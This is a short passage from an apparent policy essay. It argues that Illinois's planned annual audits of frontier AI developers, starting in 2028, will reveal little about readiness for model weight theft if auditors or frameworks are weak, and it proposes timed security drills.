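Illinois will be the first American state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. How much the audits show about a developer's readiness for weight theft will depend on what the auditors test. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can commit to an audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. An audit will also reveal little if it only checks whether a company follows its own framework and that framework is vague. In its 2025 framework, xAI wrote little more about security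 than that it had implemented "appropriate" standards, so almost any company could pass an audit against it.

Auditors could avoid this by choosing a checkpoint themselves and timing the company's answers to the six questions. The company could publish the times without naming its systems, and give the details to the state in confidence. Large customers can ask for the results of the last drill before they sign a contract, so they don't have to wait until 2028.
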